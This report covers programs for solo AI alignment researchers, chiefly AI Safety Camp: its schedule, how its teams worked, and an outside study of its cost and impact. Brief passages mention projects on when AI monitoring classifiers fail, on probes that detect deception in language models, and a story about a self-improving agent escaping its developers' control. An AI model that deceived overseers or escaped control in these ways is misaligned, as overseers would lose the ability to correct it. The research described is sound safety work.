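# Remote Collaboration Programs and Peer Groups for Solo Alignment Researchers

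## What a laboratory provides and what working alone removes

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Many alignment researchers belong to a research group at a university, company or nonprofit, but solo researchers choose and carry out their work without an employer, a supervisor or regular colleagues. Online project teams, reading groups, weekend research events and chat servers have grown up around solo researchers and replace some of what a laboratory gives its members.

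### Who works alone, and why

Nobody has a good count of solo researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety work at about 600 full-time equivalents, but that figure is the sum of staff estimates for 67 active organizations. The list includes a few one-person entries, but it would mostly omit people working without an organization on, for example, a six-month grant.

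Solo researchers live on grants, savings or a part-time job. For years the usual grantmaker was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that took applications from individuals year-round. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) reported that each of his applications to it took about a day to write and about a month to be decided, and that he would make about $90,000 that year. The fund's managers closed it in 2026 (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). Individuals can now apply to its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically grants $10,000 to $150,000, or to Lightcone Commons, a platform that plans a funding round roughly every three months.

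Some people choose to work alone. Wentworth argues for doing so because he considers the field preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers lack both the answers and an agreed way of framing the questions. In his view, newcomers with no commitment to an existing agenda are useful because the field needs new framings and established groups have already settled on theirs. He tells readers to expect to chart their own course, which he regards as a large advantage for the sort of person he is addressing. Starting outside an institution is also easier in AI safety than in most sciences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where newcomers can train, find funding and publish their own work without going through academia.

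Others work alone because no program accepted them. Fellowships are the usual way into the field, and according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), each one turns away hundreds or sometimes thousands of people. Some of those are capable applicants who cannot get a visa, live in the wrong place or cannot make the dates. The Pivotal fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, but a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* guessed that fellowship acceptance rates had stayed about constant for two years because demand grew as fast as capacity.

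*Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) is a first-hand account from this second group. Its author began a full-time move into AI safety in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications, grew discouraged, and then began offering free help to existing projects. The author recommends this to others only if they can motivate themselves and have a sufficient financial safety net. One commenter said people need six months' more money than they plan to use, and preferably a year's. Another had seen people pressured to quit jobs or degrees when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble. Fewer people can work alone full time than want to, partly because of money.

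### Three functions of a laboratory

Lasting membership in a research group gives a researcher many things. Three matter most for judging the substitutes, and each has a simple test.

Structure means the deadlines, meetings and division of work that keep research on schedule. A researcher has it if someone would notice within the week that they had done nothing. In a working laboratory, that would be the supervisor or a colleague waiting for their code.

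Feedback means criticism of the work by someone who knows enough to find its errors. The test is how soon that person finds a mistake. Encouragement and company do not count as feedback, even when they help.

Continuity means that people, projects, income and the host organization last beyond one program or event. The test is whether the same people, project and income will still be there in a year.

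A member of a laboratory starts with an answer to each of these questions, while a solo researcher has to arrange one. Laboratories can still fail their members, for example when a supervisor is absent or a contract is short.

A laboratory also supplies computing power, an institutional affiliation and sometimes a visa. MATS, a mentored research fellowship, lists $24,000 of compute per fellow and coverage of a J1 visa among the benefits of its winter 2027 program.

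### What goes missing

The best evidence on what solo researchers lack comes from four of them who described their own experience on LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment research first appears. Wentworth's guide dates from late 2021. Richard Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, looked back on four years. A software engineer described moving into alignment during 2022, and another researcher described a two-month trial in about 2023. The sample is self-selected, since all four write easily in public and anyone who drifted away without posting about it is missing. Only Wentworth was clearly doing well from working alone. The accounts also predate the recent surge in applicants and the closure of the main funder, so their practical details are more dated than their descriptions of a working week.

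#### The working week

The two-month researcher had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and planned to enter one subfield after another, work on an open problem in each for a week or two, and keep track of feelings of hope and progress. The researcher loved the freedom, but nobody said what to work on or whether the day's work was enough, and the researcher felt guilty about taking a day off. After a month of working at home, the researcher spent the second month at a desk in a local office of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and reasoning and funds much alignment research. This made a large difference, because people at the next desk forced the researcher to take breaks and gave quick reactions to the work. The researcher resolved to collaborate on future projects, partly because not wanting to look lazy to collaborators is an easy source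 of motivation.

The software engineer, whose lifelong attention problem had ruled out research before 2022, tried a more drastic remedy. Halfway through that year, the engineer began paying graduate students the minimum wage to sit alongside and do their own computer work, a practice people with attention disorders call body-doubling. Each extra hour of it produced about an extra hour of research, until it became difficult to schedule companions for more than 40 hours a week. The engineer also talked problems through with them for about a fifth of the time. Hired company can provide structure without much feedback, because a companion can tell whether the researcher is working but usually not whether the theory is wrong.

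Möhn also reported some "dawdling", which he noticed at the end of 2019 and had under control early in 2020 with the help of time tracking. He did not think productivity was his main problem.

#### Finding out that something is wrong

Möhn, who had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, began pursuing research results and jobs at alignment organizations in 2016. One job application could take him up to a week. In late March 2020, shortly after announcing that he was leaving, he added a note calling this approach probably his biggest strategic mistake and saying he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. He found the mistake himself after about four years in which nobody else had caught it.

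In December 2020 he revised this diagnosis, writing that doing projects from the start might have been fine if he had stayed in one area instead of jumping between several and starting from scratch each time. Hindsight about one career is weak evidence for either explanation, but an experienced supervisor would at least have raised both with him in the first year. When a commenter asked what would have helped, he said he wanted a mentor with time for a weekly video call who would keep nudging him back onto the right path. He also wanted the mentor to set the structure of the relationship, because he would not have known what structure was good. He still did not know how to find such a person.

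The engineer had people to talk to, but their feedback didn't help much. The year's main project, an attempt to work out what "optimization" is, began as a four-week exercise at the end of an introductory course and kept growing. Listeners never raised an objection that suggested a basic error, but they also never said they could use the idea in their own research. They usually responded with "huh, neat". After a year the engineer could not tell whether the project was worth finishing. The engineer also had no regular research contact with anyone, and wondered in print whether this was a huge mistake. Uncertainty about whether the work is worthwhile is a bigger problem in theoretical work than in programming. Möhn made the same comparison. He knew when his software worked, but he always doubted whether his research was useful.

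Wentworth advises newcomers to post their strategy on LessWrong early, along with the reasoning and examples behind it, and then to write to experienced researchers and ask for criticism. Newcomers need to ask because, he says, those researchers ignore most posts that do not look promising, partly since explaining an objection takes so much work. It is therefore hard for a solo researcher to tell whether a post got no comments because the idea is bad or because nobody qualified has read it.

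Few newcomers can learn directly from an expert, and even a willing expert has few hours to give. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, describes starting full-time alignment work in January 2026 by learning from Wentworth. She works full-time on understanding his research, while he explains it as a side gig, so a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material.

#### Lasting another year

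Möhn opens his account with a diagram of what independent research requires and explains how the requirements depend on one another. Funding comes first because it pays for the researcher's time. The researcher spends that time on research and on study, which gives them the knowledge they need to produce results. Results bring the next grant, but so do relationships with people who can vouch for the researcher to a funder. Relationships also improve results directly, since an acquaintance may criticize a draft or answer a technical question in minutes. A researcher builds relationships by living near other researchers or by travelling to meet them, and travel takes time and money.

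The requirements therefore depend on one another, and a shortage of one feeds back through the others. Möhn's case is an example. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and Möhn had not built relationships with anyone who could have persuaded other funders of his potential. Two funds turned him down. He had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance. AI Safety Camp, a program that forms research teams and could have given him structure, had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on from March to May, when the camp was to run.

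He believed that more funding would unblock every loop in the diagram, but that seems too simple on his own evidence. Nine funded months had not unblocked them, and in the same comment he said he would go back to research "especially" with a collaborator strong in mathematics and machine learning theory. He also had some contact with other researchers through a remote writing group for alignment researchers, which he organized from October 2019. He left research for software engineering, though he returned later in 2020 to coordinate applications for the next AI Safety Camp. In the comments, Linda Linsefors, who was then interviewing people in his position, made what she called a wild guess that most of them would quit after a few years, as he had, unless someone created better support.

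The two-month researcher had the same problem on a smaller scale, and after being turned down for another grant, signed up to deliver food while waiting for other answers. Wentworth succeeded in getting funded. He left a data science job in late 2018, spent about a year trying different things, won his first grant in late 2019, and had received several by the time he wrote. But he had been writing on LessWrong and researching the subject before he resigned, his undergraduate courses resembled a doctoral program, and he knew some of the people who made the funding decisions. His success is therefore better evidence of what a well-prepared person can do alone than of how working alone affects people in general.

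Researchers disagree on that wider question. Sceptics of solo work argue that no other discipline leaves its juniors without supervision, and that two unproductive years alone look worse on a CV than a mediocre doctorate. Defenders reply that much of the best alignment work has come from individuals and groups of three or four, and that organizations get steadier output from people partly by steering them into less valuable work. Both sides agree that many solo researchers never become productive, but both base their arguments only on impressions.

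### Five substitutes

In about 2023, a solo researcher asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, for an online hub for people who work alone and have in common that "nobody is telling you what to do". The researcher addressed the request to Catalyze, a new organization that planned to support independent researchers. Its representative didn't know of such a space either, but said that peer support was a central part of the plan. Another commenter suggested adding a channel to an existing alignment Slack workspace, since the field should avoid creating unnecessary workspaces, and the representative opened one called "independent-research" for the time being. Someone in the thread also argued for many small, loosely linked groups, because people who all follow one conversation tend to converge on the ideas their peers already approve of.

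Small and loosely linked is roughly how things stand. A grid of programs in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which its author admits rests partly on impressions, places reading groups and the hackathons of the organization Apart in the bottom row, among things that anyone can start this week. AI Safety Camp sits two rows higher, with programs that expect some background and lead to a real project. Solo researchers use five kinds of arrangement:

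- Remote project teams, above all those of AI Safety Camp, work part-time and online for about three months on projects that their leads propose.
- Accountability groups meet at fixed intervals so that members can state their goals and report progress to one another.
- Reading groups take a paper, book or course at an agreed pace and discuss it together.
- Research sprints, also called hackathons, give teams a short period, usually a weekend, to produce a brief research report.
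- Chat communities are standing Discord servers or Slack workspaces for a subject, a tool or a course.

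## How AI Safety Camp forms and runs remote project teams

Of the five arrangements, AI Safety Camp comes closest to giving a solo researcher a research group. Once a year, its organizers help prospective project leads improve their plans, advertise the accepted projects, and let the leads pick their teams from the applicants. The organizers don't employ participants or choose their research questions, so the lead mostly determines how much structure and feedback a participant gets.

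### From proposal to final presentation

The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Its schedule began in September 2025 because leads needed time to revise their plans and then choose their teams.

| Stage | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Leads submit a first proposal | by 28 September 2025 |
| Leads submit a revised proposal | by 19 October |
| Accepted projects go online and team applications open | 1 November |
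| Team applications close | 23 November |
| Leads finish choosing their teams | by 21 December |
| Opening weekend | 10–11 January 2026 |
| Project work | 12 January–19 April |
| Final presentations | 24–27 April (preliminary) |

The two deadlines for leads come from AI Safety Camp's call for project leads. The later dates come from the *11th edition* page on its website. The call had team applications opening and closing a week earlier than the website does.

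In that call, AI Safety Camp required the leads of research projects to have some research experience. People qualified if they were at least a year into a doctorate, had done a research internship at an AI safety organization, or had completed a research program such as MATS or an earlier camp. Other research experience could also count, and a self-taught solo researcher would usually have to qualify that way. The camp also hosts campaigning projects, whose leads needed to have overseen similar work or to have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had. Every lead had to take an active part in the project and spend at least 10 hours a week on it. One person could submit two proposals but lead only one.

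Leads could submit an unfinished first proposal, and they could use someone else's idea as long as they understood it and cited the source. In its proposal template, written for an earlier edition, AI Safety Camp tells leads to write for a potential applicant, since the final version goes on the public website. It asks them to describe the first step, what could go wrong, the backup plan and what the team will have produced by the end. It also suggests describing the most and least ambitious versions of the project. Someone working alone can leave these details vague for months because nobody else needs them.

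Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organizer to discuss the proposal. Most other help was written comments on the document, and how much a lead received depended on how many people applied. The organizers also asked former leads and a few other trusted people for comments. AI Safety Camp judged only the revised proposal, so a weak first draft did not count against leads who could address the criticism in the three weeks between the deadlines.

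The organizers judged each project on four criteria: how it would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might do, and whether the lead had the skills, commitment and time to avoid letting a team down. They ruled out any project that they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

This review may be useful to a solo researcher even if the camp turns the project down. Nobody questioned Möhn's approach for years, whereas the camp requires someone to read the plan before the work starts. With one call and some comments, a reviewer can probably catch a project that is too large or has no clear connection to safety, but is less likely to catch a technical error, partly because few people do the reviewing. AI Safety Camp's fundraising plan for the 2026 edition had one organizer coordinating all the conceptual and technical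 research and another coordinating the projects to stop or pause AI.

The camp listed 27 public projects for 2026. Many were technical, such as one to find out when the simple classifiers that monitor AI models fail. Others involved campaigning, policy or communication, including a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. Someone who wants to do alignment research therefore has fewer than 27 to choose from.

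Applicants could apply to particular projects or submit one generic application for all of them. Each project lead decided what to ask of applicants. A project simulating a market in permits for large training runs needed people comfortable with probability, strategic interaction and Python. A project on AI's psychological risks welcomed entry-level researchers. One on using consumer pressure to change AI companies was closed to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", which would exclude many regular readers of LessWrong.

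Competition for places at AI Safety Camp has grown. The 2025 edition received 405 applications for 32 projects, up 65% and 19% respectively from the year before. There were about 13 applications per project, compared with about 9 previously. The odds still seem better than at the fellowships. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites a LessWrong roadmap that puts acceptance rates at around 3–10% for selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones.

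Once the projects begin, the camp prescribes little. Teams meet weekly and plan their own working hours, though the camp expects every member to work 10 hours a week. In a 2023 call, AI Safety Camp asked for only 5 hours, including meetings. The program ends with presentations, usually at an online conference. The organizers advise new teams not to commit to anything after that, but encourage teams that work well together to continue.

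Participants don't receive a salary. When the 2026 call went out, the camp had no money for stipends and said that a late grant would let it pay only participants living in low-income countries. The stipends it had hoped to fund were small, at $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member. A solo researcher therefore needs another source of income during the camp, but 10 hours a week leaves time for a job. This makes the camp much easier to afford than the Toronto camp was for Möhn.

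Team applications for the next edition, the twelfth, open on 13 November and close on 29 November, according to Larkin's list dated 4 November 2026. Applicants should check these dates with the camp, since the list is a third party's. Anyone who misses the window will probably have to wait about a year. In its fundraising page for this edition, AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute, a small fraction of what MATS offers each fellow. The organizers also plan to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously.

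### Leading a team or joining one

A solo researcher can join the camp as a lead or as a team member, and this choice matters more than which edition they attend.

A lead keeps their own question and gains several people who work on it and may find problems with it. Shortly before the 2023 camp, Paul Bricman had tried to train a language model by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. He then led a team of three others who tested the idea on custom benchmarks and compared it with work in epistemology and metaphysics. According to the summary in AI Safety Camp (2023), this helped uncover fundamental issues in his original proposal. A researcher working alone might have taken much longer to find them.

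Leading a project involves managing people. The lead writes the proposal, reads the applications, chooses the team and guides its work. Leads can delegate tasks such as scheduling, but AI Safety Camp warns in its template that they keep final responsibility. If the person who schedules meetings fails to do it, the lead has to step in. Many people who choose solo research have never managed anyone, and the entry requirements for research projects cover research experience, not management experience.

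Leading a project also takes longer than the program's three months. A lead who applied at the September deadline waited 15 weeks for project work to begin, and the project itself lasted 14 weeks. That is a long wait for someone on a six-month grant, though they can keep working in the meantime.

A team member has a much easier start. They apply in November, and by January they have a question, a plan, a weekly meeting and a lead who knows the subject better than they do. This suits someone like the two-month researcher, who wanted more direction, much better than someone like Wentworth, because team members spend the camp working within someone else's framing of the problem.

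Completing a camp qualifies a member to lead a research project later. At least six people went from member to lead or co-lead within a year, based on the team lists in AI Safety Camp (2025) and the project leads that AI Safety Camp announced for 2026. One of them, Kuil Schoneveld, took over leading a new round of the project he had worked on. For a solo researcher without a doctorate or a fellowship, joining first and leading a year later looks like the most reliable way in.

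### What ten hours a week adds up to

Ten hours a week sounds like very little research, but it adds up across a team. In its template, the camp gives three to five people, including the lead, as the normal size. Suppose that five people each work the expected 10 hours a week for the 14 weeks of the 2026 edition:

5 people × 10 hours × 14 weeks = 700 person-hours

One person working 40 hours a week would need 17.5 weeks to match the team's 700 hours. A one-hour weekly meeting of all five members takes a tenth of the team's time, which leaves 630 hours for everything else. Under the old minimum of 5 hours a week per person, the same meeting would have taken a fifth.

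For a lead who already works on the question full time, the other four members add 560 hours, the same as one full-time assistant would work in 14 weeks. But the lead has to explain the project four times, to people who work on it for perhaps two evenings and a Saturday each week. If each of them needs 30 hours to learn the background, that takes up 120 of the 560 hours. A project that needs little background or divides easily will gain more from a team than one that depends on a single difficult idea.

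A team's total working hours grow in proportion to its size, but the number of working relationships grows faster. In a team of *n* people, each person can pair with *n* − 1 others. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A team of 23 has 4.6 times as many people as a team of 5, but about 25 times as many possible pairs (253 compared with 10).

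| Team size | Person-hours in 14 weeks | Possible pairs | Minutes per person in a one-hour meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 700 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 45 | 6 |
| 16 | 2,240 | 120 | 3.8 |
| 23 | 3,220 | 253 | 2.6 |

The last column shows why meetings get worse as teams grow. A one-hour meeting takes a tenth of the team's time at any size, but in a team of 23 nobody can explain a problem and get an answer in their share of the hour. The lead also runs out of time for individual attention. Meeting each member for an hour a week takes the lead 4 hours with 4 members but 22 hours with 22, which is more than twice the minimum the camp asks of leads.

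The number of pairs is an upper limit, because most people in a large team never need to coordinate with most of the others. Dividing 23 people into four groups of five and one of three leaves only 43 pairs within groups. Somebody then has to keep the groups working toward the same goal, which is a large job in a program where everyone is part-time.

### How teams worked in 2025

AI Safety Camp's 2025 edition followed nearly the same calendar, with research scheduled from 13 January to 25 April. The published project summaries show that leads had very different interpretations of the weekly meeting and the guidance they were to provide.

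Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, ran his project much like a small graduate course. Nearly every week he gave a talk on his research agenda and met one-to-one with each of his four team members, whom the summary calls students. If the talk and each meeting lasted an hour, he spent 5 hours a week with the team, and each member spent 2 hours a week with him. Few solo researchers get anything like that from an established theorist. Duleba has a similar arrangement with Wentworth, but she found it herself.

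The team members also helped Demski revise the paper that sets out his approach, and two of them, Paul Rapoport and Norman Hsia, became co-authors. Hsia and another member, Roman Malov, were still meeting Demski regularly when AI Safety Camp published the summary. The team recorded the talks, edited some of them, and planned to put them on YouTube eventually. For 2026, AI Safety Camp listed an Abram, presumably Demski, as a co-lead of a project on whether AI systems will keep struggling to act coherently. In return for working on Demski's agenda, the members got regular feedback from an expert and, in at least two cases, ongoing contact with him.

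By contrast, members of a US subteam of a project on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, worked mainly on individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. One member studied how language models represent the relations between words. Another built an artificial dataset to test when sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into understandable features, recover the true features. A third looked at how features emerge during training.

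Solo researchers give up the least under this arrangement. Members keep their own research questions and don't wait for each other's code. They also spend an hour a week with people who know the same tools well enough to spot a mistake. But nobody else does any of their work, so the 700-hour calculation does not apply. Each member has 10 hours a week, or 140 hours over 14 weeks, minus meetings.

The largest team, led by Valentin Slepukhin, had 23 members. It studied transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) that had learned to handle numerical time series, reasoning that a well-defined numerical task should be easier to interpret than language. The team built several interpretability methods and saw early signs that a model was calculating something like a numerical derivative. The members described their results as intermediate and planned to keep working to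 validate them.

If all 23 people worked 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, they would have put in 3,220 hours, or about 80 full-time weeks. The real total was probably lower. At least four people are listed on two teams in 2025, including one from this team, and probably few of them did 20 hours a week of unpaid research alongside their other commitments. The summary doesn't describe how the team divided its work. Nothing in the published results suggests that this team produced four or five times as much as a normal team, though one project isn't enough to conclude that large teams are inefficient.

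Autostructures, a project that explored new kinds of AI-based research tools, listed 16 people, including two co-leads and two facilitators. A group that large needs people whose job is coordination. Its teams first learned the project's design principles by building interfaces, then worked on four subprojects. Similarly, a six-person team that tried to automate safety research began by studying an existing system together and later split into three subteams.

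A team of four led by Shivam Raval tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect deception. The team wanted to work in the broader field of AI control, but chose this smaller question first, partly because control research needs a lot of experimental infrastructure. The members began in early January and submitted a paper to a workshop in mid-February. They found the probes competitive with using another language model as a judge, in line with a paper that the research organization Apollo released at about the same time. Starting with a small question gave the team a finished result about halfway through the camp, and it spent the next two months on further experiments and the start of a new project.

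### How teams get into trouble

Because the lead supplies most of a team's structure, losing the lead is a risk. In 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, the lead of a team working on "cyborgism" (the use of language models to extend human thinking), fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The other 11 members divided the work into six projects, several of them led by individual members, and an outside collaborator with more experience of prompting advised them regularly. They produced two software tools and several posts.

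This is encouraging but unsurprising for an unusually large team with outside help. A team of three or four might have nobody able to take over. The evidence is also weak. The summary in AI Safety Camp praises the participants for having gone "above and beyond", and according to a note below it, GPT-4 wrote most of the summary.

Teams can also drift from their original question. Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team set out to study variations of an algorithm for soft optimization, which means designing an AI system to pursue its goal only to a limited degree. The members spent most of their time discussing the foundations and philosophy of agents, and followed several unrelated threads. They did publish a post, and the discussion may have been necessary. For example, they concluded that a system with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal would have no reason to hold back, which weakens the intuition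 they had started from. Still, the software engineer working alone drifted in a similar way when a four-week exercise kept growing. In addition to meeting weekly, a team needs someone to check whether its members are still working on the same thing.

Failure is easier to see in experimental projects, because a method either works or it doesn't. In 2025, a seven-person team studying the errors that sparse autoencoders leave behind got stuck training another tool it needed for the analysis, and a second set of experiments was inconclusive. The team wrote a specific proposal for how someone could continue the work. It still finished with results because it also had a second project, on how language models plan ahead. The template's questions about backup plans and less ambitious versions are meant to prepare leads for this kind of problem.

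Many projects aren't finished when the camp ends. Even the team led by Linda Linsefors, who had helped to run the camp for years, still had literature to read at the end of the 2023 camp. It was reviewing how the brain represents human values, and expected to complete its report within the next few months. AI Safety Camp reported that most of that year's 14 teams were continuing their work and that some had published a paper or a post. Fourteen weeks at 10 hours a week is often enough to get results but not to write them up, so the team has to do that after its scheduled meetings have stopped.

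The organizers have limited ability to fix these problems once projects start. When planning the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp described a cheaper version in which organizers would get the program started but give teams no continuous support. An organizer later confirmed in the camp's funding appeal that donations had barely covered that version. Without regular support, and usually with no stipend to lose, a member who stops turning up faces little more than embarrassment, so the lead's best protection is to choose reliable people in December.

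"Agentic Mess", a fictional story from the 2023 edition, is about a group of open-source developers who build an AI agent that improves itself and escapes their control. The team that wrote it, led by Karl von Wendt, worked together rather well. It listed ways in which AI could become uncontrollable, published them as a map, and turned two of them into detailed stories. The project was as speculative as Gillen's, but its members had specific things to write.

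Nobody seems to have published figures on how many members drop out. The camp's summaries list team members but not who stayed to the end, and the camp was recruiting leads and asking for donations at the time, so the summaries probably understate the problem. The reported difficulties show how teams can go wrong, but not how often. The organizers could roughly estimate the dropout rate by comparing the teams at the opening weekend with those still meeting in April.

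## What happened to AI Safety Camp participants

Most teams still have work to do when the camp ends, so their final presentations are a poor guide to what they gained from it. Participants' activities over the next few years are a better guide. Arb Research, a research consultancy, published the main outside study of these activities in January 2024. It mostly covers people who attended the fourth to sixth editions, when the camp was much smaller than it is now.

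Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that the camp's organizers had commissioned it and that both of the consultancy's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in the community. They described Holton's investigation as independent, but both directors and two of the organizers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, could comment before publication. Leech also answered the survey of participants, credited the camp with his move into AI safety, and appears in the assessment as a typical success.

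### From 101 participants to eight new researchers

Arb Research tried to estimate the camp's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the camp. It used the publication records of 101 people from editions 4 to 6, which all ran online and were long enough ago to show what participants did next. It also used a survey of participants from every edition, which 24 of 249 people answered.

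The researchers first counted people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing after it, excluding the camp project and any follow-up to it. They found 21 out of the 101 people, or 20.8%. Crediting the camp for all 21 is optimistic, because applicants were already interested in the field and some would have published anyway.

The researchers then removed 13 of the 21 because they already had research experience in AI or a related field. The remaining eight, 7.9% of the original group, had plausibly changed career after attending. The researchers described Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as probably the most impactful.

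Both steps can overstate or understate the camp's effect. Someone with no research experience may have been about to enter the field anyway, while an experienced machine learning researcher may have switched to safety because of the camp. Counting publications also misses people who went into policy, engineering or running an organization. And because follow-up work didn't count, someone whose camp project grew into years of full-time research could be left out if they published nothing else.

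Four of the 24 survey respondents (16.7%) said AI Safety Camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although another passage of the assessment gives the number as five. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The 16.7% figure is probably too high, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, which is probably too low.

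Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures. He estimated a 70% chance that, if the camp continued as it was, 5–10% of participants would become researchers because of it.

### How much eight people can show

Eight is a small number, and a few more or fewer successes would have changed the result a lot. A Wilson interval shows how much chance alone could matter. It is a standard way of putting a range around a percentage, and it works better than the usual margin of error when the count is small. For an observed share *p* in a group of *n* people, the interval is

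(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 8/101 and *n* = 101, this comes to 9.5% ± 5.4 percentage points, or about 4% to 15%.

Holton's range of 5–10% is narrower, but he was only 70% confident in it. A 70% Wilson interval for the same data runs from 5.6% to 11.2%, which is about as wide. His range therefore accounts for chance but barely for the possibility that he misjudged why people changed career.

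That second kind of error could easily be larger. The formula assumes that exactly eight people changed course because of the camp. The rate falls to 5% if three of them would have done so anyway, and rises to 11% if three of the thirteen people the researchers removed did change course because of the camp. The formula also assumes that future participants will resemble those in editions 4 to 6.

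The assessment most needs a comparison group. The best one would be applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they had the same interest and probably similar skills. If 5% of them also became researchers within a few years, most of the apparent 7.9% effect would disappear. The organizers presumably still have the applications, and the 405 for the 2025 camp should include enough of these applicants to follow.

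### What a new researcher costs

To turn the percentage into a price, Arb Research divided the camp's annual budget by the number of new researchers it would produce. The organizers had proposed budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000. The number of participants, not counting project leads, had grown from 32 in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth, and the calculation assumes 100 a year. Two budgets and two success rates make four scenarios:

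| Scenario | Annual budget | Share who become researchers | New researchers | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| Lower middle | $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| Upper middle | $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| Pessimistic | $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The assessment's headline range of $12,000–30,000 covers only the two middle rows. AI Safety Camp quoted it as a preliminary result in a fundraising appeal and did not include the wider range.

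The budget makes more difference than the success rate, because the larger budget is five times the smaller and the higher rate is only twice the lower. The $60,000 rows are closer to how the camp has run recently. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp calculated that $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier years would pay two organizers $30,500 each and support 25 projects. It wanted $300,000 to host 40 projects and pay stipends. The 2025 edition raised about $103,000.

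Using the 95% Wilson interval instead of 5–10% widens the full range of the cost per new researcher to $4,000–$74,000. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, the cost would be $37,000–$187,000.

None of these figures includes participants' unpaid time. At the current commitment of 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, 100 participants give 14,000 hours. Dividing this by five to ten new researchers gives 1,400 to 2,800 hours per new researcher, or 35 to 70 weeks of full-time work. That time also goes into learning and research. Still, a low cost to donors is little help to a solo researcher deciding whether to join, because they would be contributing their time.

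Arb Research also compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which it estimated paid about $80,000 a year for an AI safety researcher and $53,000 a year for someone to build up their skills. Its example for funders compares spending $80,000 on a year of an existing researcher's work with spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher. The $40,000 figure is above Arb's own headline range. Holton tentatively preferred creating new researchers, but acknowledged that this would be the wrong choice if the field was short of money instead of people, because the new researchers would then compete for the same grants.

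By 2025, AI Safety Camp's organizers thought the field's bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and the management of organizations, as they wrote in their appeal for the 2026 edition. If they are right, a newly trained alignment researcher may well end up working alone and living on savings. The organizers still expected the field to need new people later and argued that keeping the camp going would be cheaper than rebuilding it.

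### Contacts, job applications and grants

For solo researchers, the survey's findings about contact between participants are more relevant than its estimate of new researchers. Arb Research found that the median respondent had interacted with five people from the camp since it ended, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. The median respondent would also feel comfortable contacting five people from the camp. Two people had started new AI safety collaborations, unrelated to their camp project, with others they had met there.

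Five contacts is a lot for someone who had none, and would help with the problem Möhn described of having nobody to vouch for him. But people who stayed in touch are probably more likely to answer a survey about the camp. The question covered any kind of interaction, so one friendly message could count as much as detailed comments on a draft.

Of the 20 people who answered a question about applications, 14 had listed their camp work on one. Two of the 14 considered it crucial to getting grants and safety-related jobs. Overall, 30% of respondents gave the camp the highest rating for helping their career. Most written comments were positive, and the few complaints were about how projects turned out or how teams were organized.

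Follow-on projects had raised about $600,000 in outside grants by the time of the assessment. The median funded project initially received $20,000, and some received more than $100,000. For one person living modestly, $20,000 is only a few months' income.

### Objections to the assessment

One commenter thought the assessment's basic problem was that it treated all the camps as a single program, even though their format, structure, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton said he had worried about this too. Earlier editions met in person and probably attracted more committed people, so he trusted the publication records from editions 4 to 6 more than the survey. He suggested repeating the analysis with the eighth edition, which was large enough to study by itself.

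His reply answers much of the objection, but editions 4 to 6 also differed from each other. In the discussion of a later AI Safety Camp fundraiser, Ellen named the fourth edition as one of the two worst, because the organizers had very little money and had to move it online quickly when the pandemic began. The camp received $120,000 in grants the following year. The assessment doesn't give separate results for each edition, but if few people from the fourth became researchers, the combined rate understates what a properly funded online camp could do.

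A former participant said the most important thing the camp gave him was a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and less uncertainty about whether he should be doing this work. He imagined that this works 20 times better in person, and guessed that about a quarter of his cohort had needed it. The 20 is only a guess, but if in-person camps do encourage people more, online participants today get less encouragement than he did. The 7.9% figure would not need adjusting for this, because it comes only from online editions.

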